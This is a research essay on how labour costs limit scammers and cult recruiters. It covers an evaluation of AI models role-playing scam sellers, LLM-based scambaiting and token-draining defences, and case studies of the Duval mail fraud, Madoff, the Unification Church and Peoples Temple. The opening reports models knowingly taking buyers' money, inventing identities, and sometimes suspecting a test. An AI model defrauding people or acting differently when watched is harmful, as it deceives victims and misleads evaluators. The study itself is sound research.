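Only Grok refused every time. Opus refused three times and warned the buyer four times, but in 88 conversations it dropped the fraud and agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery. In half of those it said openly that it was departing from the script. Sonnet and GPT agreed to the same terms with nearly all the guarded buyers and took the money from most of the others. Counting only refusals would have made Opus look about as bad as DeepSeek, although DeepSeek got paid four times as often.

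The buyer's scepticism mattered a great deal. When the seller played along, the three easier characters paid in 87 to 92 percent of conversations and the guarded one in 21 percent. Some sellers got past the guarded buyer by making up a name or phone number. Squire advises treating any identity offered in a chat as unverified and not paying in advance for something one hasn't seen.

Squire's instructions would also suit a pushy but honest person who charges for delivery, so a model that took the money may not have recognised a scam. The clearest evidence that models were willing to scam buyers comes from the 472 conversations in which the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it had recognised a possible scam. In 339 of these the buyer kept the money, and in 133 the seller took it anyway. One of the justifications for taking it gave the paper its title, and came from Sonnet, which had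 no furniture or van. Squire could not read GPT's reasoning, so the true number of such cases may be higher.

The payment rates are weak evidence of how human buyers would respond, because Squire wrote buyers who wanted the furniture and were open to persuasion, and told them they were in a simulation. Each model also played both seller and buyer, so a high rate could mean a skilful seller or a gullible buyer. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller, usually Opus or Kimi, suspected a test, which may have made the sellers' behaviour look slightly better than it would be in real use.

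The costs are less open to doubt. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. Under Herley's condition, with the $70 delivery fee as the gain, a scammer with those costs could answer everyone and profit if more than about one person in 4,600 paid. Someone whose labour came to $5 a conversation would need about one in 15 to pay. These conversations were short, and a month-long romance scam would cost more, but the cost could rise more than a thousandfold before reaching the $20 in the worked example.

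Refusals seem to be a weak limit on scammers at present, because a scammer needs only one willing model. Grok's perfect record doesn't protect anyone from a scammer who uses DeepSeek. Several of the most willing models also have downloadable weights, so he can run them without an account that a company could close. He still needs a listing that moderators don't take down and a way to receive the money, but Squire didn't test either.

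### Wasting the scammer's time

*Scambaiters* try to make the scammer's labour problem worse by pretending to be promising victims and never paying. According to *Beyond the Prank* (2026), they aim to waste scammers' time, learn how they operate and expose them publicly, often in videos that are partly entertainment. Some have helped the police with major investigations.

In the profit formula, a scambaiter is a deliberate false positive. Herley noticed that scambaiters could do far more damage than the hours they waste, because lowering the density of viable targets cuts the number of victims more than proportionally. In one of his examples, reducing the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the number of victims by a factor of 45. But in 2012 scambaiters worked by hand and mostly for sport, so there were too few to change the density much.

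Scambaiting by hand becomes nearly useless when conversations are cheap for the scammer. In the worked example, the scammer with the ridiculous letter spends $20 on each conversation and makes $800,000, which about 40,000 scambaiters could wipe out by wasting one conversation each. The scammer with the plausible letter and a program spends 20 cents on each conversation and makes $1.8 million. Wiping that out would take nine million scambaiters, and only other programs could supply that many.

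In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) describe a system that uses an LLM to draft replies to scammers. They ran it for five months against real scammers, in more than 2,600 conversations with over 18,700 messages. Human operators accepted around 70 percent of the LLM's drafts. More conversations were lost at the first message than at any later stage, since only 48.7 percent of the scammers answered it. The system was meant to waste scammers' time and, more usefully, to get them to name the bank account to which the victim should send money, so that the bank could close it. According to Satyam and colleagues, who used the results, this worked in about 32 percent of the conversations that got properly under way, after ten exchanges on average.

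Satyam and colleagues then modelled what happens when the scammer is a program too. The scamming program starts with the share of baiters in the population as its probability that the other side is a baiting program rather than a victim. It updates this probability after every message using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It can continue, test the other side or give up. It gains 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for each exchange with a baiter and loses 20 for giving up. The baiter must choose how hard to press for account details, since pressing makes it look less like a victim.

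The scammer's average profit turned negative once baiters made up between 55 and 60 percent of the people it contacted. Real victims were no harder to fool, and about half of them still paid at most levels of baiting, but the scammer met fewer of them and wasted more effort on baiters. Baiters collected the most account details when they made up around 45 percent of contacts, because above that share the scammer became so suspicious that it dropped most conversations early.

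The 55 to 60 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions, as Satyam and colleagues say, and two of these matter a good deal. They set the cost of talk at 5 points to match the behaviour of scammers in the 2025 trial, many of whom were probably human. If talk cost an eighth as much, the break-even share would be above 80 percent, by a rough calculation from their averages. But the model also treats everyone who isn't a baiter as a victim, and about half of these victims pay. Herley's scammers face a crowd in which hardly anyone pays, so fewer baiters would push them into a loss.

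Satyam and colleagues also simulated whole campaigns, each starting with 50 money-mule accounts. Every campaign ended because the baiters had exposed all 50. Cutting the cost of conversation to an eighth raised the scammer's profit per conversation from 29 to 40 points. But the scammer stayed in conversations longer and gave away accounts sooner, so the campaign ended after 543 conversations instead of 758, and total profit hardly changed. Spreading the same baiters over eight times as many contacts raised total profit about sevenfold.

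This suggests that being able to converse with little effort doesn't help a scammer much when he is short of accounts to receive the money. In the simulation, though, the scammer can't relieve the shortage by recruiting new mules, and he loses accounts only to baiters. Real mule recruiters would respond to the shortage, at some cost.

Satyam and colleagues conclude that an arms race between scammer and baiter programs favours the defenders. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because on the path they describe as equal improvement, the baiter's skill at imitating a victim is ahead of the scammer's skill at spotting baiters at every step after the start (for instance, 0.75 against 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1). On this path, the share of conversations in which baiters extract account details rises from 23 to 37 percent, but the scammer's profit also rises slightly. When only the scammer improves,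 the baiters' success rate falls to 2.4 percent.

If a scammer uses a program to write replies, a defender can also try to run up the scammer's computing bill. Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, propose sending a suspected scam program harmless but endless tasks, such as working on the Riemann hypothesis and then criticising and rewriting its own answer. In a laboratory test with a small open model, 50 rounds of this used 2,487 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use) as a single ordinary reply. That comparison overstates the method's effect because it sets 50 rounds against one. Asking the model to continue 50 times used almost as many tokens, and for two of the three program designs they tested it used more.

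Xing and colleagues have not shown that the method reduces fraud, and they acknowledge that a scammer can limit the length of conversations or filter out irrelevant requests. Such a limit would do little harm to a quick fraud. In Squire's test, half of the buyers who paid had done so by the third turn. A scammer who spends weeks building trust can't cut people off so early, and would have to find another way to tell a lonely person from a program pretending to be one.

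## Maria Duval's letters and Madoff's fund: two frauds that needed little personal attention

Two of the largest frauds of recent decades gave their victims almost no individual attention. More than a million people posted money to a French psychic called Maria Duval, who never saw their letters. The New York financier Bernard Madoff took billions of dollars from investors, most of whom he had probably never met. These cases don't fit well with the idea that con artists' shortage of time protected people, which implies that such frauds should have earned very little.

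### How a form letter passed for a personal one

Duval was a real person with a reputation as a psychic. She licensed her name and likeness to Patrice Runner's company in Montreal, similar to how some gurus now sell chatbots of themselves. Runner ran the operation and wrote the letters with some copywriters. In *United States v. Runner*, the appeal judge Calabresi (2025) describes the scheme stage by stage.

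Runner first rented lists of other mail-order firms' customers, and tended to choose people over 55 with lower incomes. The company sent them a letter in which Duval claimed to have had a vision about them. The letter came with a questionnaire and asked for either nothing or up to $20. Staff entered the answers into a computer, which combined passages that suited them with standard ones to produce a "psychic reading" of 16 to 18 pages. The company sent this to the customer with a request for $40 for a fuller reading. It then offered crystals, charms and ceremonies at about $45 each. It had about sixty such offers and went on sending them for as long as the customer kept responding.

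The questionnaire supplied a little real information and also sorted the recipients. Runner wasted only a form letter on each person who would never pay, whereas the scammer in Herley's model wastes hours of conversation on such people. Runner also traded mailing lists with other mail-fraud schemes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme*, so many of the people he wrote to had presumably paid a swindler before.

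Most of the other personal touches were fake. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2015), from a civil case against the people and companies behind the mailings, gives examples. A mail merge put each customer's name into the letters. Some letters enclosed notes that the psychics had supposedly scribbled during their visions, but every customer got the same printed notes with only the name and birth date changed. In 2012 the marketing director, Philip Lett, told a contractor how to fill in a table of lucky days and lottery numbers that Duval had "calculated" for the customer: two random days a month, random hours between 8 am and 9 pm, and random numbers from 1 to 56.

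Another letter promised a statue from a shaman in India. The letter said Duval had not opened the parcel because it was for the customer alone. The director of operations told the contractor to wrap the statues in brown paper and string, and to use the ones with the "made in China" label removed. A third letter asked for a photograph or a few strands of hair, in a green envelope that only Duval was allowed to open. Employees at Data Marketing Group, which handled the incoming mail, threw the green envelopes away unopened.

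### What the letters could not do

In three separate weeks of 2014, Data Marketing Group received about 1,500 letters from customers to Duval, to a second psychic, Patrick Guerin, and to the psychics of a similar scheme. Many of the customers described debts or illnesses and begged for help. Employees read the letters to record requests for refunds, but nobody replied as Duval, and the next form letter ignored what the customer had written. Customers therefore got no explanation when a talisman failed to work, and the scheme still charged $45 for the next charm when a customer mentioned an inheritance.

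The U.S. Department of Justice says the Duval letters took more than $175 million from more than 1.3 million Americans over twenty years. That is an average of about $135 each, or three purchases at $45. A Denver crew took about 150 times as much from a typical victim, even before adjusting for inflation. Some of Duval's customers lost thousands of dollars, but the number of offers roughly limited how much each could lose. Buying all sixty once would have cost $2,700.

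Runner could probably have afforded to answer people's letters. Answering 500 a week, at half an hour each, would have kept six or seven clerks busy. At $15 an hour they would have cost $3,750 a week, while Data Marketing Group was processing as much as $250,000 of Duval payments a week. Runner may have thought the form letters worked well enough. He may also have wanted to keep the operation small, since the Montreal company had no more than five employees. And if Duval had started answering, far more people would probably have written to her.

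A shortage of labour better explains the form letters themselves. The company posted about 56 million items to Americans from 2006 onwards, or roughly six million a year. Even if it had taken $250,000 every week, each item would have brought in only about $2. That had to cover the mailing list, the printing, the postage and the trinket, which left almost nothing to pay someone to research the recipient. People who could recognise a form letter were therefore fairly safe from Duval.

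### What stopped the letters

In April 2007 the Postal Service ordered Duval and a company called Zodiac Zone to stop pretending to know things about people whose names they had taken from a mailing list. The Montreal company kept sending almost identical letters under another company's name. According to Calabresi, the letters stopped only in 2014, when the government brought civil actions against the operation. Postal inspectors also held money customers had sent, and a later consent decree authorised them to return it, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced.

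Runner took longer to catch. He had hidden behind shell companies while living in several countries. Spanish police arrested him in Ibiza in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Patrice Runner*, and Spain extradited him two years later. A jury convicted him in 2023 on 14 of 18 counts, and he got ten years in prison. On appeal he argued that everyone knows magic isn't real and that his customers, many of whom bought again, had got the hope and entertainment they wanted. The court rejected this in July 2025, ruling that his lies about who wrote the letters and what customers would receive were enough for fraud. Still, the repeat purchases are good evidence that some people will keep paying a correspondent who never answers them.

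Small losses probably helped the scheme last. By September 2014, the Postal Inspection Service and Federal Trade Commission databases together held about 1,200 complaints, roughly one for every thousand victims. The company also had a customer relations manager, who handled threats to sue and decided on large refunds. His job was similar to that of Denver's coolers, but took much less time per victim.

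### How trust in Madoff spread

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which the swindler pays earlier investors with money from later ones and calls it profit. When the authorities arrested him in December 2008, his customers' statements showed 4,900 accounts with $65 billion that did not exist, and investors had lost about $20 billion of principal, according to InvestmentNews' *Madoff firm trustee seeks $50B as claw-back window closes*. Picard (2026), in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, gives the same figure for the loss. (Picard is the trustee whom a court appointed to recover the money. Some earlier press reports put the lost principal nearer $17 billion.)

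That is about $4 million per account, roughly 30,000 times what the average Duval customer lost. The comparison is a little unfair because some accounts belonged to feeder funds, which collected money from their own clients and passed it to Madoff. By the end of 2024, a government compensation fund had paid 40,930 victims in 127 countries, or more than eight for every account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department's Tenth Distribution Provides Over $4 Billion In Nearly Full Recovery*. Most of the 23,000 people in the fund's last payout had lost less than $500,000. Many victims had probably dealt only with an adviser or a fund.

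The settlements listed by the Madoff Trustee (2026) indicate how money reached Madoff. Some were with feeder funds in Ireland, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, one of which invested only with Madoff. Two members of the Cohn family, whose firm was Cohmad Securities, received fees for referring customers. Such intermediaries had a financial reason to recommend Madoff and could do so without knowing that he was a fraud.

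Friends were at least as useful. Madoff's customers included charities, relatives and his lifelong friend Edward Blumenfeld, a property developer who, according to Financial Advisor, built a fortune by investing with him for decades. The Denver crews let a mark win once and had him stake the winnings again immediately, but Madoff's investors could withdraw their gains and spend them, which made the fund look as if it worked. Madoff also had little need to tailor his pitch. Someone recommending him to an old friend already knew what the friend worried about and how much he could invest, and made the recommendation sincerely, so the friend had no lie to detect.

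Madoff did some of the persuading himself. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American regulator of investment firms, had already examined him. Kotz (2009) reports this in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, based on his inquiry as the SEC's inspector general. But a few conversations with a fund manager could bring in the savings of hundreds of people, so Madoff could take large sums from tens of thousands of victims without spending much time on each.

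### Why the insiders kept quiet

Madoff had help, although he claimed that he had acted alone. When the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) indicted five of his employees, the indictment named eight more people who had helped with parts of the fraud, including his brother Peter. The department's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014) describes how two of the five, account managers Annette Bongiorno and JoAnn Crupi, looked up old share prices and invented trades that would have earned the return Madoff had already chosen. If the gains came out wrong, they changed the dates. Bongiorno also asked some clients to return their statements so that she could alter them.

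Two programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote software that produced false trading records to show the SEC and a European accounting firm. Like Lett's contractor with the lucky numbers, they used random values to make the invented details look real. Prosecutors said Perez's programs enabled the fraud to multiply, according to Fortune (2016). So software was already saving Madoff a lot of clerical work in the 1990s and 2000s.

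The five convicted employees all worked for Madoff from 1991 until the collapse. If each had independently had a 5 percent chance of talking in any given year, the chance that all five would stay silent for those 17 years would be 1.3 percent under the simple leak formula. For silence to be more likely than not, each person's yearly chance of talking would have to be below about 0.8 percent. Some of them may have taken years to realise they were part of a fraud, which would make their silence less surprising. There is also a selection effect, because a Ponzi scheme exposed by its staff in its third year would not grow to $65 billion.

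The assumption of independence was badly wrong here. Bongiorno received more than a million dollars that she kept off her tax returns. Daniel Bonventre, the director of operations, received millions in cash and benefits, including his son's school fees, and didn't declare them either. Anyone who went to the authorities would have lost a generous income and exposed their own crimes. Once the money was gone, they had much less reason to stay silent. According to Newsday's *Five Bernard Madoff ex-workers convicted of conspiracy*, about half a dozen former employees pleaded guilty and helped the prosecutors.

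Someone close to the firm may have warned the SEC earlier, without effect. In March 2008 the SEC chairman's office received a letter from a "concerned citizen", who wrote that Madoff kept two sets of records and that the more interesting one was on a computer he always carried. The SEC had received an earlier version of the complaint in 2006, and the fraud continued for nine months after the 2008 letter.

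### The warnings the SEC missed

Kotz counted six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One of them, which the SEC received in three versions, listed about thirty warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Journalists also questioned how his returns could be so steady in two articles in 2001. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never checked with an independent party whether Madoff had made the trades he reported.

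The SEC came close to discovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 its examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for the financial industry, but they got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, an official asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said had gone through it. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and the official did nothing. At one point two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until he told one of them.

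In another case the examiners drafted a request for trading data from an industry body, the National Association of Securities Dealers, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. Kotz's expert concluded that the data would have revealed the fraud, so the examiners' limited time protected Madoff. Software could review such data far faster today, but it would not have helped with the replies that officials received and ignored.

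The failed examinations were worse than useless, because Madoff used them to reassure people. In the profit formula, they hardly raised s, the chance that someone stops the fraud, and they increased q, the chance that an investor succumbs. Some private firms did better, with less power than the examiners had. They decided not to invest because they could not see how such an ordinary strategy could produce Madoff's returns, or who could be on the other side of so many options trades.

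### What ended Madoff's fraud

The Associated Press reported that Madoff ran out of money during the financial crisis. A Ponzi scheme lasts only while its cash and new deposits cover withdrawals. Even if Madoff had kept all $20 billion of the lost principal, it would have covered less than a third of the $65 billion shown on his customers' statements. His firm had already had a cash crisis in 2006, when it borrowed $145 million against a client's bonds. By late 2008 many investors probably needed cash to cover losses elsewhere, so the scheme could collapse even though most of them still trusted him.

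The law helped the victims much more afterwards. By August 2026 the Madoff Trustee had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, about $15.5 billion, much of it from the feeder funds, banks and investors that the money had passed through.

### What a program that answers letters would add

A program that could read and answer letters would have provided the personal attention that Duval's operation lacked. It could have kept track of a customer's debts and her late husband's name, made excuses when a talisman failed, and asked people who mentioned savings for more money. Even at a dollar for each letter received, far more than Squire's simulated conversations cost, the replies would have cost perhaps $500 a week. If they had persuaded the average customer to buy ten things instead of three, Runner would have taken about $585 million instead of $175 million. That increase is a guess, and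 many of his customers may not have had another $315 to spend. But personal letters would also have convinced some people who threw the form letters away.

Such a program would also have made the fraud harder to prove. Thousands of people had received the same "unique" letter, so investigators could disprove that claim by comparing copies. The 2007 order covered only people about whom the senders knew nothing beyond a name, an address and a place on a mailing list, so it might not have covered customers whose letters the program had read. Pretending that Duval was writing would still have been fraud under Calabresi's reasoning. Runner would still have needed the customers' payments to reach him, so postal inspectors could have stopped him in the same way. Larger losses would also have given victims and their families more reason to complain.

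The program would have helped Madoff less. It could have imitated a friendly investor, but it could not have been someone's friend for thirty years or bought a real house with the profits. It could have replaced some of the staff, which would have lowered the risk of a leak, but the fraud did not end because of a leak. It might have been most useful in late 2008, when it could have written to every customer at once to talk them out of withdrawing. That might have given Madoff more time, but it would not have worked on customers who believed their account statements and were withdrawing because they needed the money.

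## The Unification Church: how much work one convert took

Maria Duval's company could afford to spend less than $2 on each letter it posted. The Unification Church, a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954, often had a member look after a possible recruit for a whole weekend, and most of those recruits then went home. The church wanted people to give up their careers, and form letters would not have achieved that. Full-time members lived together, raised money, recruited on the street and married partners whom Moon had chosen. In the West they were mostly young, educated and middle-class, and outsiders called them Moonies, a name they now consider derogatory. The sociologist Eileen Barker writes in *The Unification Church* (2018) that the movement probably never had more than a few thousand Western members in the late 1970s and 1980s.

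### From the street to full-time membership

In the 1970s recruitment often began with a conversation in the street. A reporter for The Spectator (1981) went to a weekend workshop in England, where a Finnish member called Tuiila took charge of the reporter. Tuiila had come to London to work at the department store Selfridges. A few weeks later another Finn approached her in the street with a leaflet, and she joined almost at once. One of the other guests was a young Canadian who had been in the country for only two days. (Denver's ropers also looked for people who were new in town.)

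Members invited anyone who seemed interested to a centre, usually for dinner, and then to a weekend workshop. In *Autobiography of a Former Moonie*, Scharff describes this as a series of commitments that grew in small steps. At the workshop, according to The Spectator (1984), members never left a guest alone and paid constant compliments. In San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". At Camp K, a Californian workshop, members asked guests before breakfast to recount their dreams and then explained what the dreams meant. The days could be long. ICSA's *Coping with Triggers* cites a newspaper reporter who arrived at one camp at 3 a.m. and had to get up for exercises at 6:30.

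Guests who liked the weekend could stay longer. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit called Chris who, at the movement's farm in Boonville, California, signed up for another week and then pledged to stay for three more. Nobody told him during those weeks that the farm belonged to Moon's church. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who talked to members from different parts of the United States, estimated that deception brought in about half of the new members in the early 1970s.

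### Seven conditions for a conversion

The movement had barely reached America when two sociologists began to study it. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, followed a small West Coast group from early 1962 to mid-1963. They disguised its name, but Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, identifies it as the Moonies. Its missionary, whom they call Miss Lee, had arrived from Korea in 1959. They concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

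1. The person had felt acute tension for a long time, for example over a bad marriage or a failed ambition.
2. They tended to see their problems in religious terms rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. They had found the ordinary churches inadequate and were looking for something else.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as after moving to a new town or failing at college.
5. They became attached to at least one member.
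6. They had no close ties outside the group, or those ties did not get in the way.
7. They had intensive contact with members, which meant "daily, and even hourly accessibility".

The first six conditions were enough to make someone a verbal convert, who sincerely professed the beliefs but did no work for the group. Becoming a total convert also required the seventh. Friendship usually came before belief, and Lofland and Stark write that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

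Miss Lee's first followers show how much contact conversion took. Five people accepted her message but did little about it for many months. They gave the group their time and money only after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two of the others. Living nearby also let firmer believers talk others out of their doubts as they arose. Members later spent about 11 months persuading a German woman to leave her apartment and move in with them. Two months after moving in, she was completely dedicated, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

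Ties to people outside the group could undo all this work. A newly married student grew close to Miss Lee and another member, but his wife was embarrassed by the meetings. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it.

Lofland and Stark had complete information on only 15 of their 21 converts, and they built the model from the same cases they used to support it. They also can't say how many people met all seven conditions and still refused. The seventh condition may be partly an effect of commitment, since a couple who take a missionary into their home are already fairly keen. According to Breschel, Lofland later said the model was not meant for other movements. Snow and Phillips compared it with recruitment to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in America,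 in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980). They found little support for the model as a whole, but they concluded that conversion was very unlikely without personal bonds and intensive interaction, the two conditions that take up most of the members' time.

### Friends and strangers

Rodney Stark, the junior partner in that study, later worked with William Bainbridge on recruitment by the Mormon Church. *Networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) reports their 1980 finding that missionaries succeeded far more often when they met people through friends than when they approached strangers. Missionaries who went door to door succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. If a member gave them a name, the rate was 7 percent when they kept the member's identity secret and 8 percent when they revealed it. When a Mormon invited a friend or relative home to meet the missionaries, the rate was close to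 50 percent.

At five minutes a door, knocking on the thousand doors needed for one success takes about 83 hours, plus the time to teach the person who says yes. Two meetings in a living room take two evenings, but that leaves out the months or years it took the Mormon host to become the guest's friend. Hosts also presumably invited people who already seemed interested, so part of the difference comes from whom they invited rather than from the friendship.

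Lewis (2014), in *Social Networks and Conversion*, examined data on several new religions and found that existing social networks were not always the main way converts first encountered a group. The Unification Church of the 1970s often had to start with strangers and befriend them in a weekend, which helps explain why its workshops needed so many members.

### How many guests stayed

Barker got access to the British movement after about two years of negotiation. She insisted on independent funding and a complete membership list. She chose people from the list at random for interviews, which often lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. She published her findings in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

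*Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that Barker followed over a thousand people who signed up for live-in workshops in and around London in 1979. About 90 percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's 1984 review of her book says that 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later, which is 100 and 40 people out of every 1,000 guests.

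In a study published in 1980, Galanter followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at about the same time. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. With so few guests, a couple of people changing their minds would noticeably shift the percentages, but the agreement makes it less likely that London was unusual. Galanter also noticed that the organisers controlled the balance of members and guests in small discussion groups, which they could do only if enough members were available.

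### An estimate of the hours

Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours members spent on each guest, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that 1,000 guests attend a two-day workshop and one member accompanies each guest for 14 hours a day. Finding each guest and giving them dinner takes 10 hours, and cooking, driving and lecturing take another 7. A member then spends eight hours a day with each of the 100 who join, for four more weeks.

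| Stage | People | Hours per person | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street contact and dinner | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| A member's company at the workshop | 1,000 | 28 | 28,000 |
| Cooking, driving and lectures | 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 |
| Four further weeks | 100 | 224 | 22,400 |
| Total | | | 67,400 |

Dividing the total by 40 gives about 1,700 hours for each convert who was still there after two years. That is about 210 eight-hour days, compared with the roughly 20 that a Denver crew spent on a mark. About 84 percent of the time goes to people who don't stay for two years. The effort could still be worthwhile, because a convert who worked 60 hours a week for the church would put in 1,700 hours in about seven months.

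The time members spent finding guests on the street is the least certain part of the estimate. Every extra hour they spend on each guest adds 25 hours to the total for one lasting convert. If finding a guest took 50 hours instead of 10, which is possible because members stood in shopping streets for much of the day, the total would rise to about 2,700 hours.

The group Lofland and Stark studied gives a second way to estimate the hours spent per convert. Miss Lee won five converts in her first two years. If she worked at it for 40 hours a week, each convert took about 800 hours, not counting any help from the converts. The group then moved to a large city and gained 15 more in about two and a half years. If it had 13 members on average and each gave 20 hours a week, each of those converts took about 2,250 hours. These estimates also depend on guesses, but it would be surprising if a lasting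 convert had taken less than a few hundred hours.

### The dispute over brainwashing

From the mid-1970s, worried parents heard that the movement had used irresistible techniques on their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap the converts and hold them until they gave up the faith. The idea that cults controlled people's minds gained much more support after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana.

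The academics who supported the brainwashing explanation were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, and those who rejected it were mostly sociologists, though Barker names exceptions on both sides. A task force of psychologists and psychiatrists set out the case against the cults in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986). A board of the American Psychological Association rejected the report in May 1987.

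Supporters of the brainwashing explanation pointed out that workshop guests slept little, were rarely alone and heard only one point of view, sometimes without knowing whose it was. They argued that these conditions stop a person's judgement from working properly. Their evidence came mainly from former members. Barker objects that they relied especially on people who had been through deprogramming, and that studies repeatedly found such people more hostile to the movement than those who had left on their own. Former members who suffered greatly for joining may still have been right about what happened to them, but their accounts can't show how often it happened.

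Barker responded by counting the people who left. If nine guests in ten go home and most of the rest leave within two years, the techniques are neither irresistible nor irreversible. This is strong evidence against what the deprogrammers were telling parents. A count is also harder to distort than anyone's memories, including those of current members. They told Barker that they had joined without any pressure, but she doubted them too.

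The count is weaker evidence against a moderate version of the brainwashing view, in which the workshops greatly increased the chance that a susceptible person would join. A drug that works on 4 percent of patients still has an effect, and 4 percent is a lot when the result is that someone abandons a career and spends years selling flowers on the street. But there is no comparison group of similar people who heard the same lectures without a member at their side, so nobody can tell how many of the 40 would have joined anyway because they found Moon's teaching attractive, as Barker thinks a considerable number did.

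One visitor's experience falls between the two positions. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop at Camp K under an assumed identity. She had expected brainwashing and did not find it, but the members' subtle methods influenced her more than she had expected. She knew what the group was and went there to study it, so a lonely traveller might have resisted less.

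### Was labour the limit?

If attention overrode people's judgement, the movement was short of labour. Twice as many members at the workshops, or twice as many weeks with each guest, would have produced many more converts, and the public was safe mainly because there were too few Moonies to give everyone that attention. If most people would refuse however much attention they got, more time with each guest would have added few converts. In that case the public was protected by its own lack of interest, which belongs in the profit formula under q, the chance that a person succumbs, rather than under the cost C(N).

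But labour can limit recruitment even if attention persuades nobody. If 4 percent of guests were always going to stay and the workshop only revealed who they were, the movement would still have had to feed and entertain 25 people to find one. Like Herley's scammer, it would have spent most of its effort on false positives, and with more members it could have searched through more strangers. The brainwashing dispute is about what more time with the same guests would have achieved, and Barker's figures don't show how many more converts the movement could have won by inviting more guests.

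The movement's growth offers some evidence on that. Converts become recruiters, so a group that is short only of labour should grow faster and faster. The group Lofland and Stark studied did so for a while, going from 21 converts in mid-1963 to more than 150 adherents by the end of 1964. In Britain the numbers stayed small. Barker once told a radio audience that there were fewer than 150 British members, while BRIN, a collection of British religious statistics, lists 224 in her survey of 1978–79. If 200 members and everyone they converted had each spent 20 hours a week on recruiting, at 1,700 hours per lasting convert, there would have been more than 2,000 members after five years. Barker puts the British membership at a few hundred at most.

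Members also had to raise money, so they may not have had 20 hours a week for recruiting. Labour probably limited how many people the movement could approach, but departures did more to keep it small. Even some people who had stayed for two years left. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* argues that cults with low drop-out rates would have taken over the world long ago. A group that wanted to grow also had to work to keep its existing members, as Peoples Temple and NXIVM did.

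### Which parts of the work a program could do

A text-based system could meet some of Lofland and Stark's conditions fairly well. It could remember a person's disappointments and always respond to them warmly. Total converts learned to interpret even minor events as part of a war between good and evil spirits, with themselves at its centre. Members had to be nearby to supply these interpretations, but a program could supply them by phone at any time. It could also answer someone who began to doubt at 3 a.m., when members might be asleep.

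A program could not cook dinner or fill a room with people who all agree. It could invent a group of believers in an online chat, but a recruit could not move in with them, and in Lofland and Stark's account, daily life in the commune was a major part of conversion. A program also could not replace a recruit's old friends with new ones who would notice if he stayed away. It therefore seems better suited to producing verbal converts than total ones. Verbal converts would not have been enough for Miss Lee, who wanted missionaries, but they may satisfy a guru who only wants money or admiration.

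A movement that kept its workshops could use a program to decide whom to invite. Suppose the program also took over the street contact and screened out half of the 900 guests who would never have joined, without losing anyone who would. The work per lasting convert would fall from about 1,700 hours to 1,040. If street contact took 50 hours a guest, the work would fall by about 60 percent. Both figures depend on strangers responding as well to a message as to a smiling person of their own age. That is doubtful, since even Mormon missionaries at the door succeeded only once in a thousand attempts.

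AI could make family and friends either more or less able to stop a conversion. A person who talks to a program at home still has dinner with people who disagree with it, whereas Chris was on a farm among believers. But most of Lofland and Stark's converts had nobody close enough to intervene, and some of the others kept quiet about what they were doing. The German woman's brother was strongly attached to his mother, but he waited months after accepting his new faith before writing to her about it. Conversations on a phone are easier to hide from a wife or a flatmate than a weekend away, and they can go on for months unnoticed.

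## Peoples Temple and NXIVM: how leaders extended their attention through followers

The Unification Church could spend hundreds of hours on each convert because its members did the work, and nobody expected Moon himself to befriend converts. Jim Jones of Peoples Temple and Keith Raniere of NXIVM offered or demanded a more personal relationship. Jones claimed to know what his followers were thinking, and Raniere wanted dozens of women to answer him at any hour. One man can't watch and answer that many people, so each got followers to do it for him. This greatly extended the leaders' reach, but it also gave those followers detailed knowledge of what the leaders were doing.

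### How Jones seemed to read minds

Jones, a preacher from Indiana, started Peoples Temple in the 1950s and moved it to California in 1965. It was racially mixed, which was unusual at the time, and it ran care homes and other services. During sermons Jones would pick out someone in the congregation and describe a detail of their home or illness that he apparently had no way of knowing. Rod Dickinson's *The Jonestown Re-enactment*, an art project that restaged one of these performances, says Jones got these details from hundreds of documents that he and loyal members compiled about the congregation, using people's rubbish and reports from other members. An art project is a weak source, but former members have described much the same methods.

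If two aides spent three hours each researching one person, their six hours of work gave Jones a minute or two of material. But several hundred people watched him use it, and many of them presumably concluded that he could see into their kitchens too, so he needed research on only a handful of people to seem to know everyone.

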